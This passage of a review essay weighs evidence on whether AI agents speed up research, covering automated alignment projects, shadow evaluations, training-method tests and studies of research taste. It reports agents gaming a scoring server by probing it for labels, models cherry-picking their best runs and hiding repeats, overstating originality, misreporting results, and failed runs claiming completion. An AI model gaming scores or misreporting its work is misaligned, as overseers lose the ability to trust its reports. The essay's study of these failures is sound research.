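Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own work and reported in October 2026 that it found no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

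A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview reported by *The News International* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless something changed in those weeks or he meant gains too recent or too small to show in the index. For the period the October report covers, the index is better evidence than an interview.

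Google DeepMind's result shows that having AI write most of the code does not guarantee faster progress. It does not refute METR's result, because the companies may use AI differently and each reports on an index that outsiders can't reproduce. Google DeepMind's result is also consistent with the lower factor that METR found when it included every developer's models.

A measure that more outsiders could check may be emerging. In November, OpenAI published how its models' pretraining loss had fallen over time, and on 4 December *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) did the same for Anthropic. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts ordinary text after the first stage of training, much like the score in Karpathy's loop. It leaves out the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company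 could speed up a great deal in that stage without any change in the published curve.

### What nobody has timed

No study has measured the question-to-experiment time across fields. To do so, someone would have to record when researchers first stated a question and when they got an informative result, for similar questions with and without agents. In all the impressive cases so far, such as Schwartz's particle physics calculation and the search for a propylene catalyst, the time either with or without agents is a guess.

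Progress outside AI is harder to measure. Researchers can use benchmarks to compare this year's AI models with last year's, but ecology and medicine have no such scale, and counting papers is a poor substitute when AI makes papers easier to write. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude and offers scenarios for how much AI could accelerate research. In the OpenAI study, 98% of the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this is a forecast, and they had already signed up to use AI.

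A proper trial is getting harder to run because fewer people will work without AI. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that it would choose, and trials in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Fixed tasks would prevent participants from holding tasks back, but a trial of research would then leave out how researchers choose their questions. Randomly assigning each researcher to work with or without AI would include that choice, but the trial would have to last for months, and the people who rely most on agents would be the least likely to agree to it.

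An easier way to start would be to add a question to the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, which they describe as the first snapshot in a longer programme. The next round could ask scientists when they first wrote down the hypothesis they tested most recently, a date most of them could look up. Their answers would give a first estimate of the time from question to experiment in many fields.

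## Whether agents can take an open question to a sound answer

Agents do best when a program can score each attempt. In the most striking case from AI research, an April 2026 safety project, agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23%. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, explains how the project worked.

### A question with a score

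The project is about a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for that situation, the researchers used a small language model as the teacher and one eight times its size as the student. The student had to learn which of two chatbot replies was better, but it learned from the teacher's labels, some of which were wrong. The problem was to find a training method that makes the student better than its teacher. The score was

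score = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the performance of the same student trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days. They shared findings on a forum and copied each other's code, while a separate server held the correct labels and returned only scores. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. They also did worse when the researchers made them follow fixed steps. When they chose their own steps, they tested an idea's premise with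 little compute before starting a full training run.

Many of the resulting methods were simple. One, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them at a lower learning rate.

The comparison with people makes the agents look better than they are. The two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, while the agents could invent their own. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours in total, compared with the agents' 800. But an hour of an agent's work cost only about $22.

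The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to cheat. One trick was to change the prediction for a single test item and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On a version of the task with maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On a coding version, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers disqualified these entries, but they had predicted none of the tricks, and each time they closed a loophole the agents found another.

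The better test is whether a method works on problems the agents did not optimise for. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths and made the student worse at coding. Wen and colleagues also took a method that had scored 0.78 on the small models and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production system. It gained half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied it badly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

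A follow-up project in August 2026 guarded better against this. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. For each behaviour, the score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark did not improve. For all ten behaviours, the agents' leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the gains would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

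Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the behaviours. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise an idea after seeing how it did, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. But agents that started from one of the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction. For this kind of problem, people seem to contribute most by building the benchmarks.

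### Two questions without a score

Most research questions cannot be scored automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues describe a test they devised for such questions, which they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

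Ordinary peer review would be a less reliable test. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and mention only the ones that get in.

One of the two questions was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. These models get worse without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm had to work without the correct answers for the new data and use a property specific to this type of model.

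Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. Each had $3,000 of model use, rented graphics processors, web access and five days to work. The team fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable final draft, but gave no scientific help.

The agents handled all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one worked out why four rented machines kept crashing. No agent got stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, though nine of eleven colleagues had predicted that one would. The researchers who wrote the original papers liked the literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but they rejected both of the agents' papers.

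| Grade from the original authors | Personality paper | Table-data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The table-data agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The personality paper did have one result that interested its grader, David Africa. Earlier work had shown that training a model on harmful answers to narrow questions can make it behave badly in general. The agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

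### What went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. One was a poor sense of what a publishable result requires. The personality agent studied five traits that it appeared to have chosen by hand, and measured each mainly by counting words from a list. Because it had also trained the model on text typical of the trait, the model may have learned the vocabulary without much change in personality.

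The agents were also uncreative when an idea ran into trouble. A researcher might redesign a weak experiment or look at the question from another angle, but the personality agent moved on to a new hypothesis each time. Africa observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

The agents also rarely started over. The table-data agent considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, based on small experiments with artificial changes to the data. It had more than 100 hours left but never looked for a seventh, and wrote a paper arguing that the approach could not work. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their rules may have encouraged this, because the agent had to submit a paper and could not report that it had failed.

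Both agents managed time and money badly. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration to compare three methods. The first gave some basic positive results, and the agent stopped exploring after five hours without trying the other two. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the draft again. The researchers suspect that agents learn how long work takes from human writing, and so underestimate how much they can do in an hour.

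Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions as the days passed. The conference could have rejected both papers unread because they ran onto a tenth page, one over the limit. The team had paid for one review from the best AI reviewing tool available, and one of the agents never used it.

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, the team gave the table-data question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent had the opposite problem with money, spending its $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It had used most of the budget trying out hypotheses, so it could not afford a proper test of the one it chose. It did find a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But it made no new contribution, and most of the other failures recurred.

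### Finding faults and fixing them

The agents had plenty of criticism available. Each could call on a second agent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form, and on several outside AI reviewing tools. The second agent never accepted a draft, and it made many of the same points as the human graders. For instance, it made the same complaint as Nguyen about the huge leap, writing that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage".

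The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The personality agent ran some of the stronger experiments its reviewer demanded, and one of them overturned the paper's main claim. But neither agent started again in response to the repeated rejections. The reviews listed the fatal problems among many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They also paid too much attention to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

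Kirgis and colleagues see this as a gap between generating research and judging it. If AI reviewers are already reliable, developers could train agents on the reviewers' judgments, much as Tong and colleagues did with research ideas.

The evidence for the gap is thin, though, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as discerning. The AI reviewer was also too generous, usually giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Testing whether it can recognise quality would require giving it good papers too. Even good reviews may not help an agent do better research, because an agent can know that six hand-designed statistics are too few without knowing what to try next.

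### Inventing a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test that falls between the two kinds of question, because it has a score but a high score seems to require a new idea. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method for the later stage of training a language model. The method would be compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method devised by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor Sol had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

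On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the starting method, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of running time and counted only gains within the rules, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have held it back here.

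Fable 5 and Sol both reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best, which makes a useless method look good. If chance moves the score by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs of an unchanged method will score about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Both models knew that picking the best run inflates the result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left out its own repeats. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were.

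The agents in the shadow evaluations behaved better. Kirgis and colleagues found no case in which an agent hid or misrepresented an experiment to make its final paper look stronger. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. One possible reason for the difference is that the agents in these evaluations had no score to inflate, though a score also makes progress easier to measure.

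By the time Epoch AI finished its report, newer models were available whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO, got several bad results and gave up. Even when a model had the paper's full text, it did not match the original result. Besides being short of ideas, the models could therefore fail to make a known idea work, which counts against the view that execution is a solved problem.

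This seems to conflict with the near-perfect score that agents using an older model got in the weak-to-strong project, but the two studies used very different human standards. Wen and colleagues compared their agents with two people who tuned old methods for a week, while Owen and Bye's standard was a method good enough to publish. The weak-to-strong agents could also finish a training run in under two hours and score as many attempts as they liked.

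### Whether the failures would recur

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves. Africa's review says in an aside that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", as one might expect from a reviewer who prefers their own approach. The team also discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence.

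Bias is unlikely to explain the main result, because the AI reviewer had not written a rival paper and still found many of the same faults. Whether a paper meets the page limit also does not depend on a reviewer's opinion. More time might have helped a little, since the original authors had months, but the agents left much of their time unused.

Larger studies have found similar problems. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers 100 tasks based on published work in seven scientific fields. It describes 45 failure patterns that recur across eight combinations of model and agent software, including the strongest models tested. The paper traces these patterns to one weakness: agents don't compare what they wrote with what they found, revise it when the two disagree, or check whether their approach was sound. The agents in the shadow evaluations recognized that their papers fell short,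 but many agents don't recognize their failures. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an analysis of ten models in Claude Code in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

*Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026) describes agents working on a search system for fault reports at a telecommunications company. The agents showed promise but needed what the paper calls "babysitting", and they tended to make small adjustments rather than change the system's overall design. The comparison with human work was not controlled, and the paper acknowledges that newer agents may not have these problems.

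Kirgis and colleagues intend to repeat their test with newer models on more papers. Until then, the evidence on newer models is indirect. In Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, a benchmark from November 2026, agents get twelve hours and powerful processors for each of 25 machine-learning problems, and have to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell short of the target. The same month, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead its index of general ability. These results suggest that newer models still have the weakness seen in the summer's models, though neither test used a paper's original authors as graders.

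*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) has agents choose the question as well. It covers five complete runs, and other companies' models reviewed the resulting papers without seeing the code or data. Nobody has checked how well these reviews agree with human decisions. A favourable review from a model is weak evidence that a paper is sound, because in the shadow evaluations one AI tool recommended accepting papers that experts firmly rejected.

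The strongest contrary evidence comes from the swarm experiment, in which newer agents produced 22 complete drafts and the researchers who checked part of the output found no major errors. Those agents could choose their questions, so they could drop one that led nowhere and write about another that had worked out, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had to answer the question they were given. Much of the swarm's work was also mathematical, and an agent can more easily tell when it has finished a proof than when it has enough evidence about a model's personality. No outside expert has graded the swarm's drafts as Nguyen and Africa graded theirs, so some of them might also fail for similar reasons.

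### Which part has become shorter

Agents have shortened the time from a stated question to a first result. The table-data agent took fourteen hours to go from a question it had never seen to results on six approaches, and the ideas it tested were similar to those the human authors had started with. Nobody recorded how long the authors took to reach that point, but their whole project took months.

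The first results were poor, however. They came from small experiments on artificial data, which could not show whether an approach was worth pursuing. If the time from question to experiment is counted until a result is informative, the saving is smaller than the fourteen hours suggest. The agent then had more than 100 hours to turn a weak result into a sound answer but made little progress. Agents used the time much better when they could check their progress with a program, as in the weak-to-strong project.

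A person might supply the missing judgement quite quickly. Kirgis and colleagues deliberately withheld scientific advice, so their study cannot show how far the agent would have got if an expert had reviewed its six failures on the first evening, pointed out which experiment was too small to count, and told the agent to rerun it on real data.

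## Whether agents can tell which experiments are worth running

In the autumn of 2026, researchers tested agents on experimental taste, such as knowing to rerun the table-data agent's small experiment on real data, and on problem choice, such as deciding whether that agent's alarm was worth inventing. When they have a score to guide them, the best agents now design experiments at least as well as specialists. There is much less evidence that they can pick good questions, partly because people disagree about which questions are good.

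### Designing experiments for another agent to code

An agent that writes code quickly can make up for a poor plan by trying more things, so Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to test planning separately from coding. The model under test, called the Researcher, reads the problem and describes each experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, turns the description into code, runs it on one graphics processor and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model. The Researcher never sees the code, and a monitoring model sends back any description that would leave research decisions to the Coder. Splitting the work this way does not seem to hurt performance, since Opus 4.8 did about as well through the Coder as when it did all the work itself.

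Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that solutions don't end up in training data, but they published one task that they had not used. In that task, the Researcher gets about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and has to choose 500 million to train a small model on. The score is the model's average error on clean text, with each language weighted equally. Zulu has only 12 million tokens, compared with 1.47 billion for Mandarin, so giving each language an equal share would mean training on all the Zulu text almost five times. The Researcher has 40 hours of processor time to find out whether that much repetition does more harm than good, and which spam and cookie notices to remove.

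For comparison, 24 human experts attempted the tasks, with at least two on each. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They had the same Coder and budget, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The comparison uses only the best human attempt on each task.

The compute multiplier compares how long the expert and the model take to reach the same score. Suppose the expert scores 1 after the full 40 hours. A model that reaches 1 after 20 hours has a multiplier of 40/20 = 2. If the model instead scores 0.6 after 40 hours, and the expert reached 0.6 after 8 hours, its multiplier is 8/40 = 0.2. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the results with a geometric mean, so a model that is four times as efficient as the expert on one task and a quarter as efficient on another has a combined multiplier of 1.

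GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3, which corresponds to reaching the expert's final score in about 17 hours instead of 40. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an expert's cost $9,123, including pay.

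Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that. The final scores have not accelerated in this way. Measured from a naive starting point, they have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

The compute multiplier and the final score can grow at different speeds because progress within a run slows down. Suppose each doubling of the hours adds 0.2 to the score, so an expert who finishes at 1.0 after 40 hours was at 0.8 after 20. A model that is always 0.2 ahead reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.2. Its compute multiplier is 2, but its final score is only 20% higher. If models gained another 0.2 every three months, their multiplier would double each time, while the final score would take 15 months to go from 1 to 2. Those rates are close to the measured ones,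 though the example doesn't explain why only the multiplier sped up in December 2025. The multiplier matters most to a laboratory that is short of processors, while the final score is more useful for judging whether agents find better answers than people do.

### Taste or skilful tuning

A model could do well on TasteVal by being good at lowering a number, and many researchers would hesitate to call that taste. Jaffe and Sherburn raise this objection themselves, writing that progress so far has "relied on shallow and moderate optimization" and may slow if further gains need new ideas. Kanke, who built a rival test, notes that TasteVal gives the agent the problem to work on. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) call AI research a "much cleaner field" than their own and set out to see how the result would carry over to political science.

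The human experts, however, worked in much the same way. Of their final submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known components, and 8% changed the structure of a component. Among the models, runs with a multiplier below 0.5 mostly followed a known recipe, while better runs mostly combined components. The multiplier therefore reflects more than trying different settings, and if the winning models' work counts as only optimising, the experts' work does too.

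How models handle random variation is better evidence for the critics. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely dropped an idea halfway, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. Fable 5.1 still had a multiplier of about 1.7. When the score is quick and reliable, a model can evidently do well without habits that researchers need when results are noisy.

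Jaffe and Sherburn also tested foresight directly by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to use processor time to get it. The models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the run's last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would not close 90% of it until October 2030. If the rapid rise in the multiplier came mainly from better foresight, the prediction errors should have fallen faster. The models seem to have become very efficient at searching for improvements, while their ability to predict what an experiment will show has improved more slowly.

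### Ideas before and after somebody tries them

In open-ended research, an agent also has to decide what to test. In the best-known early study of this, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had natural language processing researchers compare a model's ideas with experts' ideas. The reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. They also rated the model's ideas as more exciting, and found no significant difference on the other measures.

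Researchers later carried out ideas from the study. Kanke says the advantage of the model's ideas then disappeared, while *IdeaTaste* says it narrowed. Either way, reviewers who saw only the proposals had overrated the model's ideas. A proposal can look original because experts already know why it wouldn't work, and the problem may become clear only when someone tries it. The models in that study are now very old, but ratings of untested ideas can still be wrong in the same way.

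Kanke therefore had agents try every idea. In October 2026, he gave six models seven papers about language models. He chose papers that had appeared since August so that the models would have few follow-up studies to copy. Each model, working alone or as a team of copies, proposed five small experiments per paper. It set a threshold for each experiment's result, estimated the probability that the result would pass it, and ranked the five experiments by how much they deserved to be run. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments and produced a result for 412.

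Three models judged the results, and two others searched the literature. Together they rated 194 of the experiments (47%) as sound, valuable and new. Most of those were fairly predictable next steps, and only 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. Two-thirds of all the experiments built on the paper, about a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. When the four larger models worked on one paper, alone and in teams, the first experiment they wrote down in all eight cases was the same check of an argument in the appendix.

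The models' forecasts were informative but not very good. Kanke scored them by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the experiment passes and 0.49 if it fails. The agents averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the pass rate seen on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five descriptions did about as well, so the agent's literature search and code reading had not measurably improved its forecasts.

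The agents' rankings added even less. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment it wrote down first was the favourite about as often. The agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first, and their rankings roughly followed that order. Their top-ranked experiments were no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new, or to go beyond the paper in an unexpected way.

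Good rankings would have made little difference in this study, because the experiments took so few resources that all of them could be run. They would matter more to someone looking only for unexpected results, which made up 18% of the total. The rankings also didn't determine which experiments were run, and agents might rank more carefully if they did.

The results also show why a high success rate is a poor sign of taste. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in unexpected ways. They also set stricter thresholds, and their sound experiments passed only 25% of the time, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Half of the sound experiments that failed still gave clear evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. However, models made all these quality ratings, and two of the three judges were also being evaluated, so we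 don't yet know whether experienced researchers would consider the same 194 experiments worthwhile.

### Whether agents should agree with researchers

The November benchmark *IdeaTaste* uses later papers instead of judges to evaluate agents' proposals. Agents read the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and propose research, which the benchmark compares with what people in those areas published in 2026. It breaks each idea into parts, such as the problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and measures how much of each human paper's idea appears in at least one proposal, giving more weight to parts that papers seldom share.

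Human papers overlap with one another by only 11% to 14% on this measure. The agents reached 18% of that level on average, or about 2% overlap. For the papers they cited, they reached 26% of the human level. When the researchers enlarged some groups of proposals up to 17-fold to match the number of human papers, the overlap levelled off far below the human level.

The agents found the same problems as the human researchers much more often than they proposed the same solutions. For example, one 2026 paper deals with language models made of many specialised parts, which a computer loads as needed. Because loading takes time, the researchers trained the model to reuse recently loaded parts. One agent instead proposed leaving the model unchanged, predicting which parts it would use and loading them early.

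A different idea isn't necessarily a worse one, and fetching parts early is a reasonable idea. To test this, eleven reviewers scored 192 documents without knowing which were human papers and which came from agents. Half the documents had a counterpart in the other group.

| Average score out of 100 | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers with a counterpart | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
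| Agent proposals with a counterpart | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Human papers without a counterpart | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| Agent proposals without a counterpart | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

The agents' unmatched proposals scored worst, but mainly on feasibility and expected success. Their overall rating was barely below that of the matched ones. The reviewers correctly guessed that a proposal came from an AI 86% of the time, so the comparison was only partly blind.

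Comparing the models makes agreement with human researchers look even less like a measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, matched the most human ideas and got by far the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and scored 46.9, close to the human average of 49.5. Human researchers also had information that the agents lacked, because someone publishing in August 2026 could respond to work from that spring. The benchmark shows that agents don't anticipate what a field will do next, but it is weak evidence that their ideas are bad. It also did not include the strongest models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

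Citations are another possible standard. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) estimates the impact of an agent's idea from the citations of similar published papers. On that measure, the agents' ideas scored 21% lower overall than human papers that followed up the same work, and lower in 11 of 12 fields, with no significant difference in mathematics. But the method's predictions for real papers had a correlation of only 0.155 with their actual citations. A measure that weak may detect a difference between large groups of ideas but can't identify a good one. *TastyBench*, an earlier test that relied on citations, also suggests that they may be a flawed proxy.

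### Better studies of less valuable questions

Hall and Myers asked experts in their own field to judge designs and questions separately. They gave 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist who had supervised Hall's doctorate. The models then wrote more than 260 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which study would answer its question more convincingly and which would teach them more about something important.

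GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although the two groups differ in many other ways. The models released since January 2026 look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides who a policy affects, and almost all of them beat Snyder on design. But the graders considered most of their questions less valuable than his.

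The result on design is impressive but probably overstates the models' ability. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and he had to use data that existed. A model can propose an ideal natural experiment without checking whether the records survive. Nobody has run the proposed studies, and experience with the 2024 ideas suggests that some would turn out worse than they look.

The result on questions is harder to interpret because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether people value a research question partly because a human came up with it. This could be true of the profession as a whole, but it wouldn't easily explain the judgments of graders who didn't know which questions humans had written. A simpler possibility is that political scientists want different things from their field. In that case, a model could learn what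 one group likes, but there would be no single standard for it to exceed.

Hall and Myers and *IdeaTaste* measure different things, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. In *IdeaTaste*, agents were better at identifying the problems researchers worked on than the approaches they took. But that test gives credit for working on the same problem as other researchers, which is easy when a field has a few well-known ones. In Hall and Myers's politics study, students judged whether the question was important. The two fields also differ in their approaches. A political scientist can often answer a question well with a standard design and the right data, whereas in machine learning the approach itself is often the invention. Agents may be good at applying known designs to known problems in both fields.

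### What scientists would pursue

In the largest study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models generate hypotheses from puzzles in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science preprints. They then asked the scientists who wrote the preprints to rate how novel, feasible and likely to be true the hypotheses were, and whether they would want to pursue them. In all, 6,749 scientists took part.

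All the models proposed far fewer null hypotheses than the scientists had. A null hypothesis holds that an expected effect is absent, for example that removing repeated passages makes no difference to a language model. Such hypotheses matter because a good experiment often rules something out, and a researcher who never expects an effect to be absent will waste time looking for effects that don't exist. Bao and colleagues suggest that models learn this tendency from published research, where null results are scarce. Much of what scientists know about dead ends is in abandoned notebooks and conversations that never become training data.

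The scientists were also biased, preferring hypotheses that seemed familiar and likely to be true over novel ones. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the models' hypotheses, however highly they had rated them. The scientists knew the hypotheses came from AI, so the study can't separate their opinion of the ideas from their opinion of the source. If scientists choose this way in practice, AI could narrow research even though the reasoning models' hypotheses were as varied as those of human authors, because people would tend to pick the safest.

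Models acting as judges gave nearly everything a moderately good mark and rated model-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Encouraging them to use extreme scores barely helped. Bao and colleagues then trained a small model on the scientists' ratings. In 69% of biology pairs, it picked the hypothesis that scientists considered more novel, while the best ready-made judges did no better than chance. For comparison, the researchers found that independent reviewers of 26,731 conference submissions agreed on the better of two papers 61% of the time.

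Those figures also show how much accuracy is possible. Suppose one paper in each pair really is better and each reviewer independently identifies it with probability p. Two reviewers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.61

which gives p = 0.73. Even a perfect judge would therefore agree with any one reviewer only 73% of the time. The comparison with 69% is loose, since the reviewers scored whole papers and the scientists scored short hypotheses. But a model that agrees with experts only two times out of three may be close to the limit that the experts' own disagreement sets.

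One way around this is to keep only the cases on which experts agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) did this with 92 comparisons between proposals for AI safety research. According to Kanke, models predicted the experts' preferences little better than chance. But experts can agree and still be wrong, and this method leaves out contested proposals, where good taste might be most valuable.

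### Testing the choice of problems against results

None of these studies shows whether questions that agents choose lead to better research than questions that people choose. Kanke's study comes closest because it ran every experiment, but it had no human researchers and each experiment lasted at most 45 minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn used real outcomes and human experts, but chose the problems themselves instead of letting agents choose them.

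Kanke's proposal to give people and agents the same research budget is a good start. Both would have to choose questions from the same literature on the same day. Other researchers or agents would then carry out the projects without knowing who had proposed them. They would also have to investigate a random sample of the questions that each side had considered and rejected, to distinguish good selection from a good supply of ideas. An agent whose ideas were all excellent would do well even if it chose among them at random. Finally, experts who did not know where the questions came from would judge what the projects had achieved.

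Such a test would have to be large, because most research questions lead to little. Suppose 10% of the questions that people choose and 20% of those that agents choose produce a result others build on. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 200 projects chosen by people and 200 chosen by agents. Those 400 projects would cost $1.2 million at $3,000 each, the amount each agent in the shadow evaluations could spend on model use. If the judges got a quarter of their verdicts wrong, the observed rates would be 30% and 35%, and each group would need about 1,400 projects.

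The judges would also need time to see whether others built on the results. If they waited two years and the leading models' compute multiplier kept doubling every three months, it would double eight times during the wait, and nobody would still be using the models being judged. The judges could use earlier signs, such as whether a first experiment justified a larger one, but these might favour safe questions.

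AI companies could collect much of this evidence during their ordinary work. They would need to record whether a person or an agent suggested each project, hide that from whoever assesses the result, and set aside some computing power to run a random sample of rejected projects.

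## Whether checking can keep up with what agents produce

Agents let a researcher test far more ideas than before, but someone has to check which results are true. How much work that takes depends mostly on the field. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate answer at negligible cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

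### What a check costs

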